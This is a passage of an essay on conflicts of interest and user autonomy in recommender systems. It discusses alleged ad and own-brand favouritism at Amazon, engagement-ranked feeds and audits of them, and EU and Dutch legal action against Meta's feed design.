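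Khan and Pozen also fear that the idea would make lawmakers complacent about the platforms' size and power. This is a fair political worry, but a government could impose a duty of loyalty and still break up a dominant company or restrict how it collects data. The two approaches could even support each other, because a user who can easily leave has less need for a court to enforce loyalty.

### What a loyal recommender could and could not do

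A strict duty of loyalty would require the hotel site in the earlier example to set λ, the weight on payment, at zero, so hotel B would come first whatever hotel A paid. The site could still make money by charging travellers a fee. It could also take the same payment from every hotel, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Equal payments would still leave a conflict, because the site earns nothing when a traveller stays at home, and a loyal recommender would have to be willing to say when staying at home is the better choice.

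The looser duty that applies to US investment advisers would let the site keep λ above zero if the traveller understood and agreed. In the robo-adviser example, the company would have to tell the client something like "We expect this cash to cost you about $300 a year, and our bank will make about $250 from it" to get real consent. Few companies would want to publish that, and some might prefer to charge a fee instead.

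A loyal operator could recommend its own product if it had good evidence that the product suited the user at least as well as the alternatives. It could show advertisements, as long as it kept them separate from its advice. It couldn't do as Trivago did and remove the cheapest offer because the seller had bid too little, and it couldn't favour profitable items more strongly for the customers who trusted it most.

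The duty of loyalty forbids an operator to let its own interests, or an advertiser's, influence its recommendations, but the operator doesn't have to give each user whatever would suit that person best. A job site, for example, could still spread vacancies among its applicants. The law similarly requires a trustee with several beneficiaries to balance their interests fairly.

Loyalty is much harder to define when people disagree about what is good for the user. An investment adviser can ask clients about their goals, and anyone can compare returns at a given level of risk. Social media feeds have no comparable measure. Someone may say they want fewer angry posts and then click on them every evening, and an operator could defend showing either more or fewer of them as loyal. A court could more easily enforce a narrower rule that bars an operator from recommending an option for its own gain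 when its own evidence shows that the option is worse for the user. If the SEC's findings are correct, Schwab would have broken this rule. An operator that never checked how its recommendations affected users would not break it, so the law would also have to require operators to check.

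## Amazon: advertisements and own brands in product search

A rule against recommending what an operator knows to be worse for the user works only if the operator has checked whether its recommendations are worse. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, alleges that Amazon had checked. The FTC and 17 states sued the company in September 2023, and the FTC's *Complaint* (2023) draws heavily on studies and emails by Amazon staff. Amazon disputes the allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

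Shoppers could object that advertisements push relevant products out of sight and, separately, that Amazon gives its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, more prominence than they merit.

### Irrelevant advertisements

Amazon's search results mix organic results, which the software picks as answers to the search, with sponsored ones, which sellers bid for in an auction. The FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told senior staff in late 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertisements, and that by 2017 advertisements had taken over the top of the results page. On a phone, they are often the only results visible without scrolling. About 70% of shoppers never go past the first page.

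The FTC accepts that relevant advertisements can be useful. Its allegation is about "defects", Amazon's internal name for advertisements with little or no connection to the search. One executive collected examples, including a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt advertised to someone who wanted a Seahawks one, and buck urine advertised in the first sponsored slot for "water bottles". Bezos allegedly told executives to accept more defects because advertisements brought in more money than the company lost by making shopping worse.

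Senior executives also allegedly rejected "guardrails" such as a minimum standard of search relevance. The marketplace that Lu and colleagues studied had such a minimum. According to the FTC, Amazon instead built the "cost of defect" into its auction to maximize its earnings. If that means the cost to Amazon, the auction accounts for a shopper's loss only when Amazon loses money too. Suppose an irrelevant advertisement earns Amazon 5 cents each time it appears and costs it 3 cents in lost sales. Amazon gains 2 cents by showing the advertisement, even if it wastes 10 cents' worth of every shopper's time.

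In 2018 Amazon's economists found that the median sponsored result cost more than the organic results next to it, though the public version of the complaint blacks out the size of the difference. They added that as advertisements filled more of the page, it became "harder for customers to undo price effects" by finding cheaper listings. Another internal study found that heavier advertising lowered purchase rates and led more people to abandon their searches. Trivago's offers were for the same hotel, but a sponsored product on Amazon may be better than the products next to it, so its higher price doesn't prove that anyone overpaid. However, the fall in purchases and the rise in abandoned searches suggest that the advertisements weren't helping people find what they wanted.

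Amazon told GeekWire in November 2023 that the allegation about defects was "grossly misleading and taken out of context". It said it chooses the mix of organic and sponsored results by relevance, reviews, price and delivery speed, among other things, and that customers' feedback is consistently positive. Amazon (2026) defends advertising in more detail, saying that its early search software favoured products with many reviews and past sales, so newer and sometimes more helpful ones struggled to appear. Advertising, it says, let the makers of portable chargers reach people searching for phone cables.

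This is a real problem, and Milano and colleagues describe the same one for new films. But an auction is an odd way to solve it, because it helps only the newcomers who can pay, and established brands can bid too. Amazon could instead try new products in some slots for free.

Amazon also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider than if the highest bid always won. This estimate compares two ways of choosing advertisements, but to answer the FTC, Amazon would have to compare the current page with one that had fewer advertisements. Amazon does say that by 2019 it was using machine-learning models of relevance for all advertising in its store, so its advertisements may have improved since the events in the complaint.

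### What the trial will decide

Even if the FTC wins its whole case, that might not establish that the advertisements wronged shoppers. The two practices the FTC calls illegal are punishing sellers who offer lower prices on other sites and requiring sellers to use Amazon's delivery service for their goods to qualify for Prime, its paid membership. The FTC treats the advertisements as evidence of monopoly power, reasoning that a company with serious competitors couldn't worsen its search results and keep growing.

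Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that Judge John Chun will hear the case in Seattle, without a jury, from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to keep that date, because a related trial in California may start late. Amazon has asked the judge to dismiss part of the case, according to *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, an Action Network campaign page.

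In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought another suit, alleging that Amazon misled advertisers about its auctions and cost them more than $20 billion. The alleged deception would affect shoppers only if sellers raised their prices to cover the cost. The Next Web's *Nobody can predict Amazon’s ad reserve prices, including Amazon* reports Amazon's point that the FTC assumed in its damages model that sellers did not raise them.

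### Amazon's own brands

The FTC alleges that Amazon changed a panel of expert recommendations to favor its own brands. The panel originally showed the product that outside reviewers, such as the *New York Times*'s Wirecutter, considered best. After Amazon bought Ring, which makes video doorbells, Ring's staff complained that the panel was recommending other companies' doorbells. Amazon's head of search objected to anything that would "stack the deck in our favor", but the FTC alleges that Amazon later blacklisted some competing products. Where Amazon sold a product of its own, it allegedly showed the panel only if the experts' recommendations included that product. For example, someone searching for a tablet would see the panel only if it included Amazon's Kindle.

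Labels can't warn shoppers about a missing recommendation. Nobody outside Amazon could tell whether it had suppressed a panel or the experts had no view on that search. Researchers without access to the company's emails can therefore study only what appears.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *When the Umpire is also a Player*, examined recommendations on Amazon's Indian site. Starting from one product, their software followed every recommendation to the next product page until it had covered 10,775 backpacks and 5,352 batteries. On each page it recorded the organic recommendations, labelled "customers who viewed this item also viewed", and the sponsored ones. The researchers then counted how many other product pages recommended each item.

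| Average number of pages recommending an item | Organic list | Sponsored list |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's batteries | 46 | 520 |
| Other brands' batteries | 11 | 9 |
| Amazon's backpacks | 45 | 164 |
| Other brands' backpacks | 34 | 52 |

At least 94% of Amazon's own products appeared in a sponsored list, while more than half of the other brands' products never did. Amazon's brands made up only 0.3% of the batteries, but in a simulation of a shopper clicking from page to page, they received nearly a quarter of all the batteries' exposure in sponsored lists.

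Dash and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for a product's rating and popularity, the seller's rating and whether Amazon handled delivery. Amazon-brand batteries received about 15 times as many sponsored recommendations as similar batteries, and about 2.6 times as many organic ones. Amazon's backpacks received about twice as many sponsored recommendations as similar backpacks, but about 17% fewer organic ones. The sponsored lists promoted Amazon's backpacks heavily even though shoppers who were browsing didn't favour them.

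The regression left out price, so lower prices could explain some of the difference. The comparison also includes thousands of products whose sellers may never have tried to buy an advertisement. The 0.3% of batteries amounts to fewer than twenty products, which Amazon may have chosen to advertise everywhere. The organic list is also an imperfect baseline, since advertisements affect what people view later.

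The researchers also could not tell whether Amazon's brands paid for their slots. When Congress asked about this in 2019, Amazon replied that it gives up advertising fees whenever it keeps a space for itself. In the formula from the hotel example, p for an own-brand product is then the extra profit on a sale minus the fee another seller would have paid. Shoppers have no reason to care which amount is larger, because neither measures how well a product suits them.

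The evidence from search results is weaker and more mixed. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) summarises a study by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay of the search results that individual consumers saw. For some search terms, Amazon seemed to rank its own brands above competitors with similar prices, ratings and delivery options.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera found almost no favouritism by Amazon towards its own offers. They used over a million daily observations from Amazon's German, French and British sites to measure how visible each product was in organic results across the whole marketplace. They first compared the visibility of identical products when Amazon was the default seller and when another company was. Amazon had a significant advantage in only one of eight samples, where best-selling products on the French site were 4.9% more visible when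 Amazon sold them. They also compared Amazon Basics products with close competitors and found that the Amazon Basics products were between 46% and 50% less visible.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Amazon could favour its brands in some popular searches without this showing up across a whole marketplace. Jürgensmeier and Skiera also left out sponsored results, where Dash and colleagues found the largest gap. Together, the audits give better evidence that Amazon's brands benefit from sponsored results than that the company favours them in its organic ranking.

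Both kinds of study compare products with similar recorded characteristics, and the results depend on which characteristics the researchers hold constant. If they leave out something shoppers care about, such as battery life, a deserved high rank can look like favouritism. Holding too much constant can hide favouritism. Jürgensmeier and Skiera held sales rank constant, for example, but a product may sell well because Amazon promoted it last year. Another test compares the sales of products shown in the same position. If own-brand products in third place sell less than other products in third place, the software has probably ranked them too high. Researchers using this test don't have to list everything that makes a product good, but they need sales data.

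An outside audit can therefore show that own brands get more exposure than similar products, but not why. The cause could be an instruction from a manager, a generous advertising budget, or software that has learned that cheap batteries sell. Evidence of intent usually has to come from emails like the ones about Ring. The extra exposure doesn't necessarily harm shoppers, since someone steered to an Amazon battery may get a good battery for less. The European Union's Digital Markets Act doesn't require proof of harm to shoppers. It forbids the largest platforms to favour their own offers and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, so regulators badly need a measure of favouritism that both sides accept.

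### More effort and fewer alternatives

Nobody stops a shopper from scrolling. Amazon labels its advertisements, whereas Trivago barely disclosed the fees behind its green price, and the better product is usually still on the site. What the advertisements change is the effort of finding it. Roughly, it is worth looking at one more result if

q × g > c

where q is the chance that the next result beats the best one so far, g is how much better it would be, and c is the cost in time and attention. In an invented example, a better water bottle would save the shopper $3 and each look costs 25 cents' worth of effort. If one result in five is better, another look is worth 60 cents and the shopper carries on. If useless advertisements fill three-quarters of the slots, only one result in twenty is better, another look is worth 15 cents, and a sensible shopper stops. They pay $3 too much even though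 every bottle is still available.

By itself, this looks like only a loss of convenience. The shopper passes Frankfurt's test, since they are content with wanting a bottle and with not wanting to spend the evening looking for one. They are also responding to a good reason, because saving effort is worthwhile. If wasting people's time were enough to violate their autonomy, every badly arranged shop and clumsy website would violate it.

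The case is different when the page misleads the shopper about q. People judge what is available partly from what they have just seen, so someone who sees six expensive bottles may conclude that bottles are expensive and stop searching because of a false belief the page created. Labels can prevent this only if people notice them. Dash and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 Amazon customers, half of whom didn't realise that product pages contained advertising. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2021) alleges that Amazon fails to disclose clearly which search results are advertisements. According to the FTC, Amazon saw an opportunity in advertisements "designed to blend into the shopping experience".

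Purpose also matters, since the owner of a clumsily arranged shop gains nothing when customers can't find what they want. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon measured how its advertisements worsened search, saw that they were profitable anyway, and added more. That would fit Klenk's definition of careless influence, and it would give even the patient shopper who finds the best bottle reason to complain about how the company treated them. The complaint is mild as long as the advertisements are labelled, the stakes are a few dollars, and a better shop is easy to reach.

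Market power affects that last condition. The FTC says that Amazon's sales kept growing at double-digit rates while its search got worse. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey, consumers overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favours its own products, but most said that proof of it wouldn't change how they shopped. Jürgensmeier and Skiera take this as a sign of market power. It could also mean that people know about the bias and think the quick delivery is worth it, in which case they have knowingly accepted the exchange. The survey can't separate the two explanations, because resigned customers and contented ones would make the same purchases.

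The allegation about prices therefore matters more for autonomy than it first seems to. Shoppers can reach another store in seconds, and an AI shopping assistant could search several, though it may have sponsors of its own. But if Amazon punishes sellers for charging less elsewhere, a shopper who leaves may find the same bottle at the same price. According to Rhodes, the FTC and the states estimate that the pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. If the FTC proves its case, Amazon will have made its own page harder to use and leaving less worthwhile. On Pettit's view and on relational accounts, that is a loss of freedom or autonomy, even though each extra scroll is trivial.

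Better labels would correct false beliefs but wouldn't reduce the effort of getting past advertisements, since a labelled advertisement takes up as much of the screen as an unlabelled one. Dash and colleagues suggest limiting the difference between a product's exposure in sponsored lists and in organic ones. A minimum relevance requirement for advertisements, like the one Amazon's executives allegedly rejected, would be simpler to apply to search, and sellers could still advertise bottles to people looking for bottles.

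## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A shopper on Amazon can see the advertisement that is in the way. In a social media feed, nobody pays for the position of an ordinary post, so a ranking can work against the user only through u, the operator's estimate of what the user values. This is also harder to show, because there is no cheaper offer of the same thing to compare a post with.

### What a feed adds up

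A feed ranked by engagement scores each post with a weighted sum of the probabilities that the user will take various actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the actions that two platforms predicted. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok, according to a December 2021 report, predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

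In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, while a reply and a two-minute stay have weights of 10 each.

| Post | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.40 |
| An insult aimed at a politician | 5% | 6% | 3% | 0.95 |

A feed ranked by engagement can put an insult above photos, even when the user is four times as likely to like the photos. The ranking counts a furious reply as much as a grateful one. An operator can count blocks and reports against a post, but most people who dislike a post scroll on without doing either.

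Engagement earns the operator money because advertisements appear between the posts. If every fifth item is an advertisement worth one cent, a user who scrolls through 50 items brings in 10 cents and a user who scrolls through 100 brings in 20, whether or not the extra 50 items benefited them. The operator therefore gains from longer visits, whichever posts cause them. This alone doesn't show a conflict of interest, since people also stay longer when a feed is better.

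### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when longer visits are good for users. They assume that the platform's operator only wants its users to be happy, so a profit motive can't explain any bad results. They compare the operator to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

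In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose to the impulsive self.

Three quantities describe the posts. The value v is an average post's worth to the reflective self, on a scale where 1 is the worth of whatever else the user could do in that time. The span s is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested. The chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", is written m here.

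A visit then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − s) posts on average and gains v − 1 from each. After that the user would like to leave but can't until a post fails to hook them, which takes another m/(1 − m) posts on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self and each costs 1 in lost time. So, on average:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

gain to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − m/(1 − m)

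Suppose that v is 1.5 throughout.

| Feed | s | m | Posts per visit | Gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Posts that are harder to stop scrolling | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| The same, taken further | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, taken too far | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the visit from 10 posts to 14. One raises the user's gain to 7 and the other cuts it to 1, but an operator that measures only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps making the posts more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly stops coming, because a visit would leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the longest visit is always one that leaves the user with no gain.

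Moreishness can be good for the user, since the posts that hook people are often ones they enjoy. If the value of a post in the original feed rises with moreishness, say v = 1.5 + 0.4m, the user's gain peaks at 6 when m is 0.5 and the visit lasts 11 posts. The longest visit, nearly 19 posts, comes when m is about 0.9, and again the user gains nothing.

An operator that understood all this and served only the user would stop at 11 posts. An operator funded by advertising would earn more by showing 19, so its interests conflict with the user's. It also has less reason to find out what the extra eight posts are worth to the user.

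In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users can quit as soon as visits stop being worthwhile, which limits how long an operator can make a visit. But if quitting would cut the user in the table off from friends, at a loss of 3 for each missed visit, they would keep coming until a visit was worth −3, and the operator could stretch it to 18 posts. The model also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth. People who underestimate how long they will stay could keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

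The model can show only that a post's engagement may not match its value to users. How much the two differ on a real platform depends on its posts, and measuring the difference requires asking users.

### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the screen while it collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts the participant followed. The extension left out advertisements. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each post, including how angry its author seemed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

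The chronological posts are a useful comparison because they reflect whom the user has chosen to follow. If the ranked feed is angrier than those posts, the user's choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference.

The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. (Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.)

| | All posts | Political posts |
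|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked posts (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the posts in place of the readers.

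Milli and colleagues expected the ranked posts to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The last row of the table matters most for autonomy. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, they preferred it only very slightly overall, and they preferred the chronological selection for political posts. Kleinberg and colleagues describe this kind of gap, though here it is modest. The ranking did serve people political posts they didn't want, but this wasn't true of the feed as a whole. The audit also can't show that the unwanted political posts kept people on the platform.

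The participants came from a paid online panel and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The chronological feed also partly reflects the ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The results are from Twitter in early 2023. X has since published code for a feed that predicts a different set of actions, and someone would have to repeat the audit to learn whether it has the same effects.

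People who feel worse about their political opponents right after reading a post may not feel that way for long. In another 2023 study that Milli and colleagues cite, Guess and colleagues changed the ranking of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on political hostility between two weeks and three months later. The experiment couldn't detect slower effects, such as writers learning to post whatever ranks highly.

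### Ranking by what users say they want

One possible remedy is to rank posts by users' stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten posts each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

However, most of the improvement came from participants removing posts by their political opponents and posts attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Users may therefore get a feed that fits their own values better but shows them less of how other people think. This is not an objection from the standpoint of autonomy, since people are entitled to choose one-sided reading. Any harm would be to public debate, so a case for limiting such feeds has to rest on other people's interests rather than the user's.

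The side effect may also be avoidable. There were only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and the extra tilt towards the reader's own side disappeared.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the same gap more closely in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but in the mock feed they hadn't engaged with reliable sources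 any more than with unreliable ones.

In later interviews, each participant arranged a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds resembled a ranking by likes and shares even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Unlike the simulated feeds from the Twitter audit, they mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. One likely reason for the difference is that participants chose from a set of posts the researchers had balanced. People may also be more even-handed when choosing posts for a stranger than for themselves.

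The second point limits what the study can tell us, because choosing for someone else, or describing an ideal, tends to draw out people's opinions about what a news feed ought to contain. Kim and colleagues also left out four people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour, so the study shows how people explain the gap but not how common it is. One participant liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many more. Another realised during the interview that they didn't always care about or agree with the posts on their "For You" page.

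Four of the 20 produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a company would about how to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and chose attention-grabbing posts. Asking people what they value doesn't help much if they can't tell which headlines fit those values.

### The case for trusting behaviour

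An operator could reply that people answer surveys as the person they would like to be. What they read is better evidence of what they want, because they spend their own time on it. If someone says they want serious news but spends an hour on celebrity gossip, perhaps they like gossip and are embarrassed to admit it. On this view, an operator that overruled their clicks to help them become who they want to be would be the one failing to respect their choices.

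This argument is serious and fits some of the evidence. Kim's participants had good reason to give their coins to respectable sources while researchers were watching. Their choices with the coins don't show that they regretted the posts they had clicked on a few minutes earlier.

The usual reply comes from Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy. Someone who scrolls late into the night and wishes they hadn't has two real desires, but on reflection endorses only one. The desire they endorse need not be wiser or more high-minded, since a person could also decide on reflection that they want more gossip and fewer articles about tax.

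But people sometimes regret a pleasure for bad reasons. Someone whose parents thought all leisure was idleness may regret an evening they enjoyed. Gerald Dworkin requires that nobody has manipulated a person into their endorsements, and this condition applies to guilt as much as to taste, so reflection can't always settle what a person wants. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, but this is a starting assumption that their mathematics can't justify.

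A better reply is that people's behaviour gives conflicting evidence about what they want. People also delete apps, set time limits and announce that they are leaving for good, and Kleinberg and colleagues observe that those who publicly quit are often the heaviest users. Scrolling and quitting both require people to give something up, and an operator that counts only the scrolling has picked the behaviour that sells advertising. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a time were no less happy, and some seemed happier. If hours of use measured how much people valued the feed, giving it up should have made them less happy.

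Neither clicks nor survey answers are conclusive evidence of what a user wants, and a large gap between them is a reason to investigate. The complaint about autonomy is weak when someone merely claims higher tastes than they have, but strong when users have tried to cut down, the operator has data showing this, and the software keeps getting better at defeating their attempts. In the latter case, the operator's conduct is careless influence in Klenk's sense.

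### The European Commission's preliminary findings on Meta

European Union regulators are now making a similar accusation. On 10 July 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) cites infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In the Commission's view, these features constantly show users new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", much as posts in the model hook the impulsive self before the reflective self can decide to stop.

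In its preliminary findings, the Commission objects to the design itself and considers that Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use Instagram and Facebook at night, and about how its short videos and stories could lead to compulsive use. It also thinks the existing safeguards are inadequate, because users can easily dismiss the time-management tools, including those that Meta switches on by default for teenagers, and parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to understand them.

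Meta may still examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the announcement does not prejudge the result. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue, according to *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (Hajdari, 2026). Five months earlier, the Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding about the same four kinds of feature in TikTok, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a Verfassungsblog commentary on the Meta findings, calls their legal basis contestable and regards the decision as largely strategic and symbolic.

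The Commission currently thinks Meta should switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks in screen time, and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". An advantage of switching features off by default is that nobody has to decide what is good for the user. People who like autoplay can turn it back on, and they would make that choice before the next video starts. Kleinberg and colleagues would add that the benefit depends on the posts, because autoplay does little harm to someone watching videos they are glad to have seen.

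A requirement that feeds be "less engagement-oriented" is much harder to enforce. An operator could halve the weight on replies, double the weight on viewing time and claim to have complied. A regulator would need a measure of what users value that doesn't rely on engagement. Milli and colleagues asked their participants whether they wanted to see posts like the one shown. That question is an easy place to start, and a regulator could require a platform to ask it of a random sample of users before and after each change to the ranking.

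The Commission has since proposed new legislation. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The second proposal, published in November 2026, would let users disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This is weaker than what the Commission wants from Meta, which is to have these features off by default. The Digital Services Act already gives users a similar option, a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Such options help people who already know they want to stop and can find the setting, but people who have never questioned their scrolling are unlikely to look for them.

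## Bits of Freedom v. Meta: the right to a feed without profiling

Until January 2026, when Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands found the setting for a chronological feed and turned it on, both apps switched back to Meta's personalised feed when users reopened them, and often when users moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this in September 2025 and won, largely because the judge thought the design interfered with users' autonomy.

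### Three rules on recommenders

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling, as quoted in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. Profiling here means automatically personalising content based on patterns in someone's data or behaviour. An app with separate recommenders for its main feed, short videos and comments must offer such an option for each.

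Article 27 also covers other online platforms. They must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their recommendations, and why. If a platform offers a choice of rankings, Article 27(3) requires it to let users select and change the ranking directly and easily on the screen where the content appears.

Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Designers call these "dark patterns". As DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) points out, that term appears only in the Act's preamble, which covers practices that impair choice "either on purpose or in effect". A claimant therefore doesn't have to prove that the interface was meant to impair choice.

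None of the three articles requires a platform to make the feed without profiling the default.

### The design that undid users' choices

Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, according to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its summons. But they were hard to find. Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that it opened a menu. The iPhone app had a small "v" beside the words "For you", and on Facebook users had to go to a separate menu.

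Users who found the chronological feed lost it when they closed the app. To read their direct messages or see their activity overview, they had to return to the profiled feed. Users who sorted comments by date had to do so again under each post. The chronological feed also had a prominent arrow leading back to the profiled one.

Bits of Freedom (2025) argued that Meta wants users in the feed where it can show them as many advertisements as possible based on their interests and behaviour. If so, Meta had a conflict of interest, because it gained whenever a user gave up on switching feeds.

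### The ruling of 2 October 2025

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which supervises Meta because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin. Then the Dutch government fell, and the country was due to vote on 29 October. Rejo Zenger, who leads Bits of Freedom's policy work, explained the decision to sue in an interview (Jahangir, 2025, *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*). He said a regulator's decision would apply across the EU but might take months, while a Dutch court could rule quickly, though only for the Netherlands. About 9.9 million people there use Facebook and 8.2 million use Instagram.

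Bits of Freedom chose summary proceedings, in which a judge gives a fast, provisional ruling. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* lists what the judge found on each screen:

| Screen | How users could avoid profiling | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Switch directly from "For You" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Open a menu behind the logo | No |
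| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Find a switch behind a label or by swiping | No |
| Instagram comments | Switch directly | Yes |
| Facebook home | Go through a menu to another page | No |
| Facebook Reels | No such option | No |
| Facebook comments | Switch from "Most relevant" to "Latest" | Yes |

The resets were a separate breach, and they affected even the screens that passed this test. The judge's reasoning, quoted in Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, was that choosing the chronological feed is deliberate because it takes an active step, but opening another section of the app isn't a deliberate choice to return to the profiled feed. Users who wanted to avoid profiling had to choose again each time they opened the app, which the judge said "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The judge also linked this autonomy to the freedom to gather information, which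 is essential to an election.

According to DLA Piper, the judge found it plausible that the resets caused choice fatigue. The judge was assessing their likely effect, not counting people who had given up. The assessment seems safe, since many people will eventually stop repeating a choice that an app keeps cancelling.

The judge gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last and to make the option easy to reach on the screens where it wasn't. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The judge refused to make Meta label its feeds as "Profiled" or show pop-ups about the choice. The judge didn't decide whether the chronological feed's missing functions made it a dark pattern, because Bits of Freedom had not tied any claim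 to them.

### Delay, appeal and compliance

Meta argued that any orders should lapse after the election, and also that it would need six to twelve months to carry them out. Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply. This may go too far, because lawyers often make arguments meant to be judged separately. But if the judge had accepted both, the orders would have expired before Meta had to do anything.

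The day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the orders until 31 December (*ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886*, 2025), so Dutch voters went to the polls with the old design still in place. Meta had asked for another month, saying that the changes affected the core of its systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom wanted a temporary fix, but the judges thought it would save little time and carry much greater risks.

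Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling. It had originally named a period at least twice that long, while Bits of Freedom had considered two weeks enough. Most Dutch users could now choose between a feed that Meta compiled from their profile and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. About 4% had to wait until at least mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. If that share applied to Facebook alone, it would mean about 400,000 people.

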